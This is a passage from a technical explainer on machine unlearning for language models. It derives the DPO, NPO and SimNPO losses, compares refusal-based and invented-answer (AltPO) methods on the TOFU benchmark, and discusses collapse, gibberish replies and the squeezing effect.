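It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score, and Z(q) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r(q, a) = β × ln(π_best(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)) + β × ln Z(q)

Computing Z(q) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the implicit reward, which needs only the model in training, π_θ, and the reference model:

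R(a) = β × ln(π_θ(a | q) / π_ref(a | q))

The implicit reward is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was in the reference model and negative if it has made it less likely. Rafailov and colleagues put it into the Bradley–Terry formula and take the negative logarithm:

DPO loss = −ln σ(R(a⁺) − R(a⁻))

When training starts from the reference model, both rewards are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Its gradient is

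−β × σ(R(a⁻) − R(a⁺)) × [∇ ln π_θ(a⁺ | q) − ∇ ln π_θ(a⁻ | q)]

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The σ factor sets the strength of both pushes. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model strongly favours the rejected answer, and shrinks towards zero as the model comes to favour the preferred one. Gradient ascent has no such weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without it could make the model degenerate.

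Unlearning papers often multiply the loss by 1/β, as Zhang and colleagues do, or by 2/β. This changes the size of the steps but not which answers the loss favours.

### A loss on the gap

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that during training the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 40. The rewards are then −0.5 and −4, the difference is 3.5, and the loss is −ln σ(3.5), or about 0.03. This is close to the minimum of zero, even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had not changed and the rejected answer's had fallen by 35.

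Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it using a single prompt about whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to other ways of writing "yes", which was harmless.

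In their geometric explanation, each step moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. If these are nearly the same, as for "No" and "Never", the difference points in a direction largely unrelated to "No", and some third token may lie further in that direction. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the effect to similar answer pairs, and finds it on test questions as well as the training data.

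In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a cross-entropy term for the preferred answer. So a developer who uses a refusal as the preferred answer in unlearning can't assume that the model will end up giving it.

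### Preferring a refusal

IdkDPO applies this loss to the forget set, with the original answer as a⁻ and a refusal as a⁺. Maini and colleagues tried it for TOFU and found it unstable and hard to optimise. They switched to ordinary fine-tuning on refusals (IdkNLL) but kept the name "Preference Optimization", so a reader of the TOFU results could easily mistake the method for DPO.

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) attribute the instability to the choice of preferred answer. A stock refusal is the same for every question and is nothing like what the model would have written, so making the model likely to produce it takes large changes to the weights.

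For a question about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, the original answer begins "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are distinguished" and an invented alternative begins "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are unique". Up to "are", both answers have the same tokens in the same context, so the terms in the gradient formula that raise and lower their probability cancel exactly. Training therefore acts only from the point where the answers differ. A refusal shares no opening with the original answer, so DPO also lowers the probability of "The parents of", which is the normal way to start a reply, and raises the probability of "I", for a question that looks like thousands of harmless ones.

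Refusals then spread to questions the model should still answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that forget-set and retain-set questions resemble each other, so raising the probability of a refusal on the former also raises it on the latter. The usual retain loss does little to prevent this. In the paper's experiments, a model fine-tuned on refusals with such a loss refused most retain-set questions, even though the average per-token probability of the correct answers hardly changed.

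An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 given the ones before it. If the probability of the first token falls to 0.1, the model will start its reply differently nine times out of ten. But the average probability over the 20 tokens is still 0.955, and the retain loss rises by only about 0.12.

The same researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people and then tested it on others:

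| | Original model | IdkNLL | IdkDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility score on other real people | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 63.8% | 62.5% | 62.2% |

The utility score is a harmonic mean, so a single component near zero brings the whole score close to zero. The nearly unchanged MMLU accuracy suggests that the model retained most of the knowledge it no longer output. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that DPO-trained models answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

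One remedy is to turn the preference round on the retain set. The answer-preservation loss in *A Closer Look* treats the correct answer to a retain-set question as preferred and a refusal as rejected:

−(1/β) × ln σ(β × ln(π_θ(correct answer | q) / π_θ(refusal | q)))

It has no reference model, and its weight grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the correct answer. When the researchers combined it with refusal fine-tuning, utility on other real people was 0.53.

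### Preferring invented answers

Mekala and colleagues' own method, alternate preference optimisation (AltPO), keeps the DPO loss and changes the preferred answer to a false but plausible reply to the same question. It has three steps.

1. Show the model a forget-set question with its answer and ask for another version with different, plausible facts. The instruction includes no worked examples, because these biased the results.
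2. Repeat this five times per question, sampling at random so that the alternatives differ. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed, the model produced a florist and a chef, a dentist and a financial advisor, an audiologist and a veterinarian, and a chef and a scientist (twice).
3. Pair each alternative with the original answer, shuffle the pairs and fine-tune on them with a retain loss:

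AltPO loss = average of −(2/β) × ln σ(R(alternative) − R(original)) + λ × (cross-entropy on retain-set answers)

The five alternatives make the data five times as large, so Mekala and colleagues train for two passes instead of ten to use the same amount of computation as other methods.

The method uses several alternatives because a model trained on only one would learn to state it with confidence. Training on five pushes the model towards different answers and leaves it less certain.

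The model that writes the alternatives has not yet unlearned the true answers, so it might reproduce them. For a question about how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his work, three of the five published alternatives mention a painter and an author. This agreement suggests that the model was repeating what it had learned in different words. Mekala and colleagues recognise the risk and propose using another model that was never trained on the forget set.

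### Results on TOFU

TOFU's two scores do not measure whether replies about the forgotten authors make sense. Forget quality uses the probabilities of sentences written in advance, and model utility excludes the forget set. Mekala and colleagues therefore added two measures.

**Forget utility** is the share of forget-set replies that a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, accepts as coherent and consistent with the question. False answers and clear refusals pass, but gibberish and replies that change the person's name fail.

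**Cleanness indistinguishability** applies the same statistical test as forget quality, but to a small classifier's estimate of the probability that each reply is not gibberish. A tiny value means that the text quality of the replies is enough to identify the unlearned model.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B-chat on the 10% split, averaged over three random seeds. NPO penalises the original answer without using a preferred one.

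| | Forget quality | Cleanness indistinguishability | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| IdkDPO | 0.37 | below 10⁻²⁵ | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The forget-quality column is not enough to rank the methods. If a model matched the retrained one perfectly, its p-value would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.74 is no better evidence of forgetting than 0.68. IdkDPO's score is also an average, with a spread of ±0.26 between seeds. The methods differ clearly in the quality of their replies. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the AltPO model said her father was an actor and her mother a military officer. The NPO model answered a similar question with a string of word fragments.

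IdkDPO's 0.65 is more surprising, because the judge counts refusals as passes. About a third of IdkDPO's replies were neither a refusal nor a sensible answer, and one sample reads "hh alloof. hopefully." A loss on the gap allows this, because training can widen the gap by making the old answer much less likely without making the refusal likely. On the 1% split, every IdkDPO reply passed, but model utility fell to 0.52.

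AltPO lost points mainly for small changes to people's names. Its forget utility was 0.83 on both smaller splits, and its forget quality was 0.26 on the 5% split and 0.94 on the 1% split. On a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it again had the best forget utility (0.86, against 0.63 for IdkDPO and 0.26 for NPO), but its cleanness indistinguishability was only about 0.00003, meaning its replies were easy to distinguish from the retrained model's in that test.

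These results call for some caution. Mekala and colleagues tried 36 combinations of learning rate, β and retain weight for the preference methods and chose the best by forget quality and model utility, the same scores they then report. This probably inflates the scores of all the methods. The tuning may also explain why IdkDPO passed the 0.05 threshold here but failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used one learning rate throughout. Mekala and colleagues also report NPO's forget utility as 0.20 in their main results and 0.52 in a later comparison, and do not explain the difference. Both figures are below those for IdkDPO and AltPO.

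### Which parts of AltPO matter

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Mekala and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on the same 10% split:

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the alternatives only | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| DPO-style loss with the alternatives only | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
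| Cross-entropy on the alternatives plus gradient ascent on the original | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| AltPO with alternatives from a model that never saw TOFU | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The top row shows that ordinary relabelling with invented facts has the same weakness in practice that its loss has in theory. Most replies are plausible, so a user might think the model had forgotten, but a test of the probabilities can still distinguish it from the retrained model almost as easily as before unlearning. Writing the loss in DPO form doesn't help if it omits the original answer.

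Cross-entropy with gradient ascent trains on the same two answers as AltPO. With the factor of 2/β, the two losses have the same gradient at the start, when AltPO's weight is 1. They differ afterwards because AltPO's weight shrinks once the probabilities of the two answers have moved apart, while gradient ascent has no such weight. About half of the replies failed the judge's test after training with cross-entropy and gradient ascent, compared with 12% for AltPO, which is good evidence that the weighting matters.

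The number of alternatives also made a difference. The last column below gives the average probability that the model assigns to its own replies on the forget set:

| | Forget quality | Model utility | Confidence in its replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| AltPO, 1 alternative | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, 2 alternatives | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
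| AltPO, 5 alternatives | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, 10 alternatives | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Every version passes the 0.05 threshold, though the one with a single alternative barely does, with a forget quality of 0.06. When the model that never saw TOFU wrote that alternative instead of the original model, forget quality was 0.44, which fits the suspicion that the original model's invented answers contain some of the truth. Confidence falls steadily as alternatives are added. Mekala and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it moves the model further from the retrained one, which gives its wrong answers with fairly high confidence.

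### The objection that AltPO teaches falsehoods

AltPO trains a model to say untrue things about people, so it fails the honesty standard of Gu and colleagues, who argue that a made-up answer misleads a user more than admitting ignorance does.

The retrained model also makes things up. *A Closer Look* had GPT-4o judge the answers of TOFU's retrained model to forget-set questions, and it classed 74% of them as hallucinations. A defender can argue that plausible errors are therefore part of the target, but the researchers behind the paper question the target itself. They worry that a person who asked for deletion couldn't tell whether a wrong answer came from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary errors. Other people might also believe the false claim, and the person might then have to reveal the truth to correct it. The researchers recommend that unlearned models avoid the subject or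 show ignorance.

Mekala and colleagues reply that using several alternative answers keeps the model unsure, so a developer could add a filter that withholds low-confidence answers. They also treat AltPO as a first step that removes the knowledge, and leave developers to decide afterwards whether the model should guess or say "I don't know".

The confidence figures give only modest support to the suggested filter. An average of 0.78 is lower than the original model's 0.99, but it is still high for answers that are mostly false. Whether a threshold would catch them depends on how much their scores overlap with those of true answers, which an average does not show. Treating forgetting and the choice of reply as separate steps is a stronger defence, at least for a developer who does the further training. A model released straight after AltPO will still invent biographical details when asked.

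Training a model to state falsehoods about the targets might also lead it to state falsehoods about other people. Mekala and colleagues expected the retain loss to prevent this, and on TOFU, model utility, which covers real authors and world facts, stayed at 0.62. Ye and colleagues got a worse result with real public figures. On Llama-3-8B, AltPO cut accuracy on questions about the targets from 0.923 to 0.281, the largest drop among the seven methods they compared. But accuracy on the retain set fell from 0.921 to 0.528, and the score on the hallucination test HaluEval fell from 0.708 to 0.454, compared with 0.662 after NPO. AltPO still did much less damage than plain fine-tuning on invented facts. For each point of accuracy lost on the targets, it lost 0.61 points on the retain set, while plain fine-tuning lost 1.30.

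Ye and colleagues treat contradictory alternatives as a defect in the data, while AltPO relies on them to keep the model uncertain. Model utility on TOFU was 0.62 with one alternative and 0.63 with ten, so the contradictions did no visible harm there. Ye and colleagues' evidence against contradictions comes from ordinary fine-tuning on passages, where the loss has no rejected answer, so it does not directly show that contradictions harm AltPO.

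## Penalising only the unwanted answer

IdkDPO and AltPO both need a preferred answer. IdkDPO uses refusals, which spread to questions the model should still answer, and AltPO uses invented facts, which are false. A developer can avoid choosing a preferred answer by training the model only to make the original answers less likely. Gradient ascent is the simplest way to do this, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an attempt to make it stable.

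### Gradient ascent and collapse

For forget-set questions q with original answers a, the loss is

gradient ascent loss = average of ln π_θ(a | q)

This is the cross-entropy, summed over an answer's tokens, with its sign reversed. The rationale is that if ordinary training taught the model these answers, reversing it should remove them. But the reversed loss has no lower bound, because ln π_θ goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), which compares 14 unlearning methods, excludes plain gradient ascent for this reason and calls it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method".

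The size of the updates adds to the problem. *CE-U* (2025) explains that the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it is 99 times larger for a token at 0.01 than for one at 0.99. In ordinary training this factor is useful, because the updates shrink as the model learns the token. When the sign is reversed to make the model forget, the updates are smallest while the model still knows the answer and close to their maximum once the answer is gone.

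Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple classifier whose scores are weighted sums of its inputs. They show that once the classifier has forgotten an example, the gradient for that example is roughly the input itself, so every further step moves the scores by about the same amount. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves a related result for networks with several layers. As gradient ascent drives the cross-entropy towards its maximum, the logits grow, and the weights or gradients of the final layer can then grow without bound.

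In a language model, the weights that produce the unwanted answer also produce every other answer. Zhang and colleagues call the result of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". Model utility soon drops to zero, and forget quality improves briefly before it drops too. On TOFU's 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. On the 5% and 10% splits, it rose for a while without reaching 0.05 and then fell to a tiny value. The brief improvement makes sense because the original model prefers the true answers too strongly, and long ascent removes that preference along with everything else, so the model passes closer to the retrained model on the way.

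*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the end state. After gradient ascent, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model asked about the professions of an invented author's parents repeated the word "always" over and over. The probability of the true answer and its word overlap with the reply were both 0.00, which on their own would look like perfect forgetting.

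Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable, since unlearning is meant to undo earlier training. They object to the speed of the divergence, and designed NPO to slow it down.

### From DPO to NPO

The derivation starts from the DPO loss, −ln σ(R(a⁺) − R(a⁻)), where R is the implicit reward. Multiply it by 2/β and delete the preferred answer's reward. With a now standing for the original answer, this leaves

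−(2/β) × ln σ(−R(a))

Deleting a reward is the same as setting it to zero, and an answer has a reward of zero when it is exactly as likely as it was in the reference model. NPO is therefore what DPO would become if the preferred answer's probability never moved. Substituting R(a) = β × ln(π_θ / π_ref) and σ(−t) = 1 / (1 + e^t) gives the usual form:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (π_θ(a | q) / π_ref(a | q))^β)

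Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a lower bound. The ratio inside the logarithm is always positive, so the loss stays above zero and approaches it only as the old answer's probability approaches zero.

The constant β controls how far the two methods differ. When β is small, ratio^β is close to 1 + β × ln(ratio), and the loss is then close to

(2/β) × ln 2 + ln(π_θ / π_ref)

The first term and π_ref do not depend on the model in training, so only ln π_θ, the gradient ascent loss, is left to minimise. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients also become identical as β goes to zero.

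At any larger β, the gradient differs from that of gradient ascent by a single factor for each answer:

gradient of the NPO loss = average of W × ∇ ln π_θ(a | q)

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

Gradient ascent has W = 1 throughout. In NPO, the weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. For one answer and β = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight W | NPO loss | Change in gradient ascent loss |
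|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 6.3 | −10 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.13 | −50 |

A fall of 20 in log-probability makes the whole answer nearly 500 million times less likely, but spread evenly over 40 tokens, it multiplies each token's probability by only about 0.6. A long answer can therefore lose most of its weight after a modest change to each token.

The weight depends only on β multiplied by the fall. With β = 1 it reaches 0.013 after a fall of 5, but with β = 0.01 it is still 0.76 after a fall of 50. Raising β therefore makes the method gentler, and it stops penalising the unwanted answer earlier.

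Fan and colleagues found that in real runs the weight stays near 1 for most answers during the first pass over the data, so early training is much like gradient ascent. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) tracked the average weight on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B and found that it falls quickly after that. It concludes that NPO tends to forget incompletely, whereas gradient ascent forgets too much. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) estimated how each update affects performance on the forget and retain data. Both effects were notably smaller for NPO than for gradient ascent, so the weight protects other knowledge partly by weakening the forgetting.

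### How much slower NPO diverges

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about the speed of divergence in logistic regression, a model that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the sigmoid function to make a yes-or-no prediction. Training is plain gradient descent with a fixed step size η, on the forget loss alone. The theorem assumes that:

- the number of forget-set examples, n, is no larger than the number of weights, and no input is a combination of the others;
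- the inputs and the starting weights are of limited size, and no input is close to zero;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by n.

Because of the last assumption, unlearning one example hardly changes the prediction for another.

The theorem describes how far the model's scores on the forget-set examples have moved from their starting values after t steps. For gradient ascent, this distance is η × t / √n, up to constant factors. For NPO, with a step size of at most 1, it grows like √n × ln(1 + C × η × t / n), where C is a constant. The distance therefore grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

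A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that gradient ascent lowers an answer's log-probability by 1 at every step, and that NPO lowers it by W. Once the fall d is large, W is about 2e^(−βd), so each further unit of d takes more steps than the one before. With β = 0.1, the totals are roughly:

| Steps | Fall under gradient ascent | Fall under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
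| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

NPO never converges either, because it keeps lowering the probability of the unwanted answer, but a developer has far more time to stop training before the model breaks.

This theorem is only weak evidence about language models. A language model has many layers that share weights across all questions, and TOFU's questions closely resemble one another, so the near-orthogonality assumption fits poorly. The theorem also doesn't cover retained knowledge, text quality or similarity to the retrained model.

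The theorem also assumes a different optimiser from the one used in the TOFU experiments. It covers plain gradient descent, in which a smaller gradient means a smaller step. The experiments used AdamW, a common training algorithm that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If the weights of all the old answers shrink together and there is no other loss, AdamW will cancel much of the shrinkage. The weights then mainly shift the updates towards answers that the model still gives. Adding a retain loss changes this, because the retain gradient takes up a growing share of each update as the penalty fades. This may partly explain why NPO did so much better with a retain loss when the forget set was large.

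### The original experiments

The claim that NPO avoids collapse comes from two sets of experiments that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024. The smaller set used synthetic data, which let them compute the distance to the retrained model directly.

The experiment used 200 generated forget-set points and 1,000 generated retain-set points, each consisting of 16 random numbers and a yes-or-no label. The labelling rule differed between the two sets, so "yes" was more common in the forget set and "no" in the retain set. The model had 128 trainable weights on top of a fixed random layer. For each set, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the retrained and unlearned models, which is zero when they agree exactly. When the two sets occupied different regions, the original model's divergence from the retrained model was 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain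 set.

Every method except relabelling with random labels brought the forget distance below 0.005 within the first 1,200 of 2,000 training steps. Under gradient ascent, the retain distance kept growing, even with a retain loss. Under NPO and DPO with a retain loss, it rose slowly and then levelled off. NPO with a retain loss gave the best trade-off between the two distances. Its path came to match that of gradient ascent as β decreased, as the theory predicts.

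Each method had its own tuned learning rate, and gradient ascent needed a rate 10 times lower than NPO's to stay stable for the full 2,000 steps. When both sets came from the same region, the rate had to be 500 times lower. Gradient ascent therefore diverged even with much smaller steps.

The larger experiment used TOFU and Llama-2-7B-chat. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten passes over the forget set with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and averaged the results over five random seeds. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, IdkNLL, IdkDPO and KTO, another preference method. For most of these they also tried adding a retain loss or a penalty for departing from the original model on the retain set.

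On the 1% split, some of the older methods passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05, and the NPO versions came close to a perfect score. On the 5% split, only NPO versions passed. On the 10% split, every method without NPO failed, and only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of its model utility. The NPO runs were also steadier, and their forget quality levelled off after several training passes.

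These comparisons take each method at the pass where its forget quality was highest. This favours gradient ascent most, because it did well only briefly and at unpredictable times, so its failure on the larger splits even with this advantage is convincing. It also inflates NPO's scores somewhat. The evidence that IdkDPO fails is weaker, because Mekala and colleagues later succeeded with tuned settings.

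Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set:

| Share of TOFU to forget | Result for NPO with a retain loss |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | Forget quality above 0.05; no other method passed |
| 50%, standard retain weight | Forget quality about 0.001; other methods much lower |
| 50%, retain weight 5 | Forget quality above 0.05, model utility above 0.55 |
| 90%, retain weight 12 | Forget quality above 0.05, model utility above 0.55 |

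TOFU provides the alternative answers needed for truth ratios only for the standard 10% forget set, so the researchers measured forget quality for these larger sets on those questions alone. They consider this a reasonable stand-in for the full set, but it leaves most of the forgotten authors untested.

The 90% result is best understood as a stress test, because nobody would choose unlearning when retraining takes far less work. Retraining takes five passes over the 400 question-and-answer pairs in the retain set, while unlearning takes ten passes over the 3,600 pairs to forget. The result still shows that the NPO loss can remain stable over a long run if the retain loss is strong enough.

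### What the models say afterwards

At its best, a model unlearned with NPO gives fluent wrong answers, much as the retrained model does. In Zhang and colleagues' sample replies, a model trained with NPO and a retain loss keeps the structure of the original answer but changes the facts, and it answers other questions fluently and correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while the NPO loss removes the specific facts.

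Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the models' predictions on the forget set moved from the original model's. This distance grew very large under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO. They advise against maximising it, as some earlier work had tried to do. A retrained model still writes normal sentences about an author who wasn't in its training data, so its predictions for most of the tokens in an answer should be close to the original model's.

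Later tests found many worse replies. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured what percentage of replies to the forget-set questions of TOFU's 10% split were gibberish. It was 100% for gradient ascent, 23.58% for NPO, and zero for both refusal training and the retrained model. One NPO reply began sensibly, describing the respect that civil engineers enjoy, then repeated "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." This NPO run also damaged answers on the retain set, where word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.901 to 0.318. The result may therefore reflect a badly balanced run more than NPO at its best.

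Mekala and colleagues did use a retain loss with NPO, and model utility stayed close to the original on the two larger splits. But forget utility, the judged share of sensible replies about the forgotten authors, was low:

| | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
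| Retrained model | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

NPO's replies got steadily worse as the forget set grew. Gradient ascent's scores follow no pattern. It scored 0.97 on the 10% split, but that run had a forget quality of only 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a model utility of 0.35, so the replies were coherent without successful forgetting. With a retain loss, gradient ascent scored 0.01 on that split, yet Lu and colleagues found no gibberish in the replies from their own version of the same method. Mekala and colleagues chose their settings without regard to the text of these replies, so whether the chosen run produced coherent replies was largely luck.

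Models can also produce nonsense in response to questions unrelated to the forget set. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), researchers asked a model trained with a version of NPO for the best way to catch a butterfly. It started a normal sentence and then produced a string of "1. P 1. P". The researchers picked this example to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often such replies occur, but they found it by searching for harmless questions that standard benchmarks miss.

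### Why the loss leaves the reply open

The NPO loss depends on one quantity per question, the probability of the original answer. One TOFU question is which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and the original answer is that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". If three models give this exact sentence the same tiny probability, they have the same NPO loss on this question, even if one replies that she writes in Mandarin, another that she mainly writes in English, and the third repeats "always". Only the first has plausibly forgotten the fact and can still hold a conversation.

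A retain loss helps the model keep writing normal sentences in general, but it covers only questions outside the forget set. DPO and AltPO give the model some guidance on how to answer forget-set questions, because their losses include a preferred answer. Mekala and colleagues attribute NPO's nonsensical output to the lack of this guidance.

Lu and colleagues make a related objection to any loss that pushes the old answers' probability as low as possible. They measured the probability the retrained model assigns to each original answer in the forget set. These probabilities varied widely, since some answers are easy to guess from the retained data and others are nearly impossible. Pushing every probability towards zero therefore overshoots by a different amount on each question. NPO's weight does not correct for this, because it compares the current model with the original one, not the retrained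 one.

Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the old answer loses moves to other answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a single step of gradient ascent and finds that most of the lost probability goes to the alternative that was already most likely, which it calls the squeezing effect. This happens because the step lowers the penalised token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the leading alternative gains most.

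The table below shows one step of size 1 at each of two moments in training, with invented probabilities for the next word. The penalised word is "English".

| Next word | While "English" is likely | After one step | Once "English" is unlikely | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "English" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "Mandarin" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| "French" | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
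| "German" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

While "English" is still likely, penalising it makes all the alternatives slightly more likely. Once it is unlikely, "French" and "German" lose almost half their probability in a step, although neither was penalised, and "Mandarin" ends up with nearly all the probability. Continuing to penalise a forgotten answer therefore takes away the model's other options. NPO's weight is smallest at this stage. With a weight of 0.24, the same late step would raise "Mandarin" only from 0.80 to 0.83. The weight does not change the step's direction, so NPO reduces the squeezing effect without removing it.

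If the most likely alternative is a false answer, as in the table, the outcome looks like forgetting. But for a whole sentence, the most likely alternatives are often paraphrases of the same fact. Li and colleagues found this in NPO models on TOFU's 10% split. In their example, the probability of the original sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap between the model's reply and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply, "She mainly writes in English," still stated the same fact.

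That example alone is weak evidence, because a model that had never heard of the author might also guess English. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the whole set. They sampled many replies from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had a language model rate how similar each was in meaning to the original answer. The most probable fifth were the most similar. Replies from the NPO model scored only slightly below that top group, while the retrained model's replies were much less similar.

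During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the top group of replies more likely while suppressing the original sentences. The whole distribution later broke down under gradient ascent, but under NPO the top group kept its probability to the end. NPO's main advantage, its stability, therefore also preserves paraphrases of the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, give evidence that the model's existing preferences steer the whole run. They trained two small Llama models with NPO on TOFU's 5% split for 70 steps and collected the final models' replies to questions held out from training. They then went back to checkpoints saved every 10 steps and calculated that, at each one, an NPO update would make those final replies more likely. They conclude that NPO has a stable implicit target, although its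 loss doesn't specify one. The finding shows that training moves consistently towards some set of replies, but not that these resemble what the retrained model would say.

The squeezing effect does not account for every bad reply. Gu and colleagues examined the first token that models produce on biosecurity questions after gradient ascent and NPO. The probabilities were extremely concentrated, often on a few rare or irrelevant tokens, whereas the single-step analysis predicts that already likely tokens should gain probability. Their NPO model answered a question about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, with abnormal repeated tokens. The single-step analysis treats each logit as something training can move separately. In a real network the logits share weights, so hundreds of updates aimed at other tokens can raise a rare one as a side effect.

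Based on their explanation, Li and colleagues designed a remedy that penalises the model's own most confident replies along with the original answer. In their tests, the probability of the original answers and of their close alternatives fell together, and a judge rated the replies as both more natural and less similar to the original. This makes it harder for the model to keep giving the old fact through a close alternative. But every term in the new forget loss is still a penalty, so what the model says instead depends on what it already knew and on the retain loss.

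## Changing how the penalty is shared among examples and tokens

NPO gives each answer a single weight, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original, or reference, model. Fan and colleagues argue that this comparison misdirects training, because the reference model had learned some answers much better than others. They call this problem reference-model bias and propose SimNPO, which drops the reference model. Later methods set the penalty separately for each token.

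### Reference-model bias

Early NPO training resembles gradient ascent because every answer starts with a weight of 1, whether the model has memorised it or barely learned it. In Fan and colleagues' runs on TOFU's 5% split, NPO reduced model utility more than SimNPO did in the early passes.

The bias continues later in training, because NPO eases off after the same fall in log-probability for every answer. Take two 40-token answers and β = 0.1, with invented log-probabilities:

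| | At the start | After a fall of 20 | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | −2 | −22 | −60 |
| Barely known answer | −60 | −80 | −60 |

Both answers now have a weight of 0.24. The memorised answer is still far more likely than in the retrained model, while the other started at the retrained model's level and has now fallen below it.

To test this, Fan and colleagues split the 5% forget set into two halves of 100 questions. They trained the original model on the retain set and one half only, then applied each method to both halves:

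| | Original model | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

NPO failed on the half that the model had memorised, and SimNPO passed on both halves. This is the best evidence for the bias, but the original model scored only 0.01 on questions it had never seen, where it should have resembled the retrained model. If the two halves contain questions about the same authors, learning one half may have changed the model's guesses on the other.

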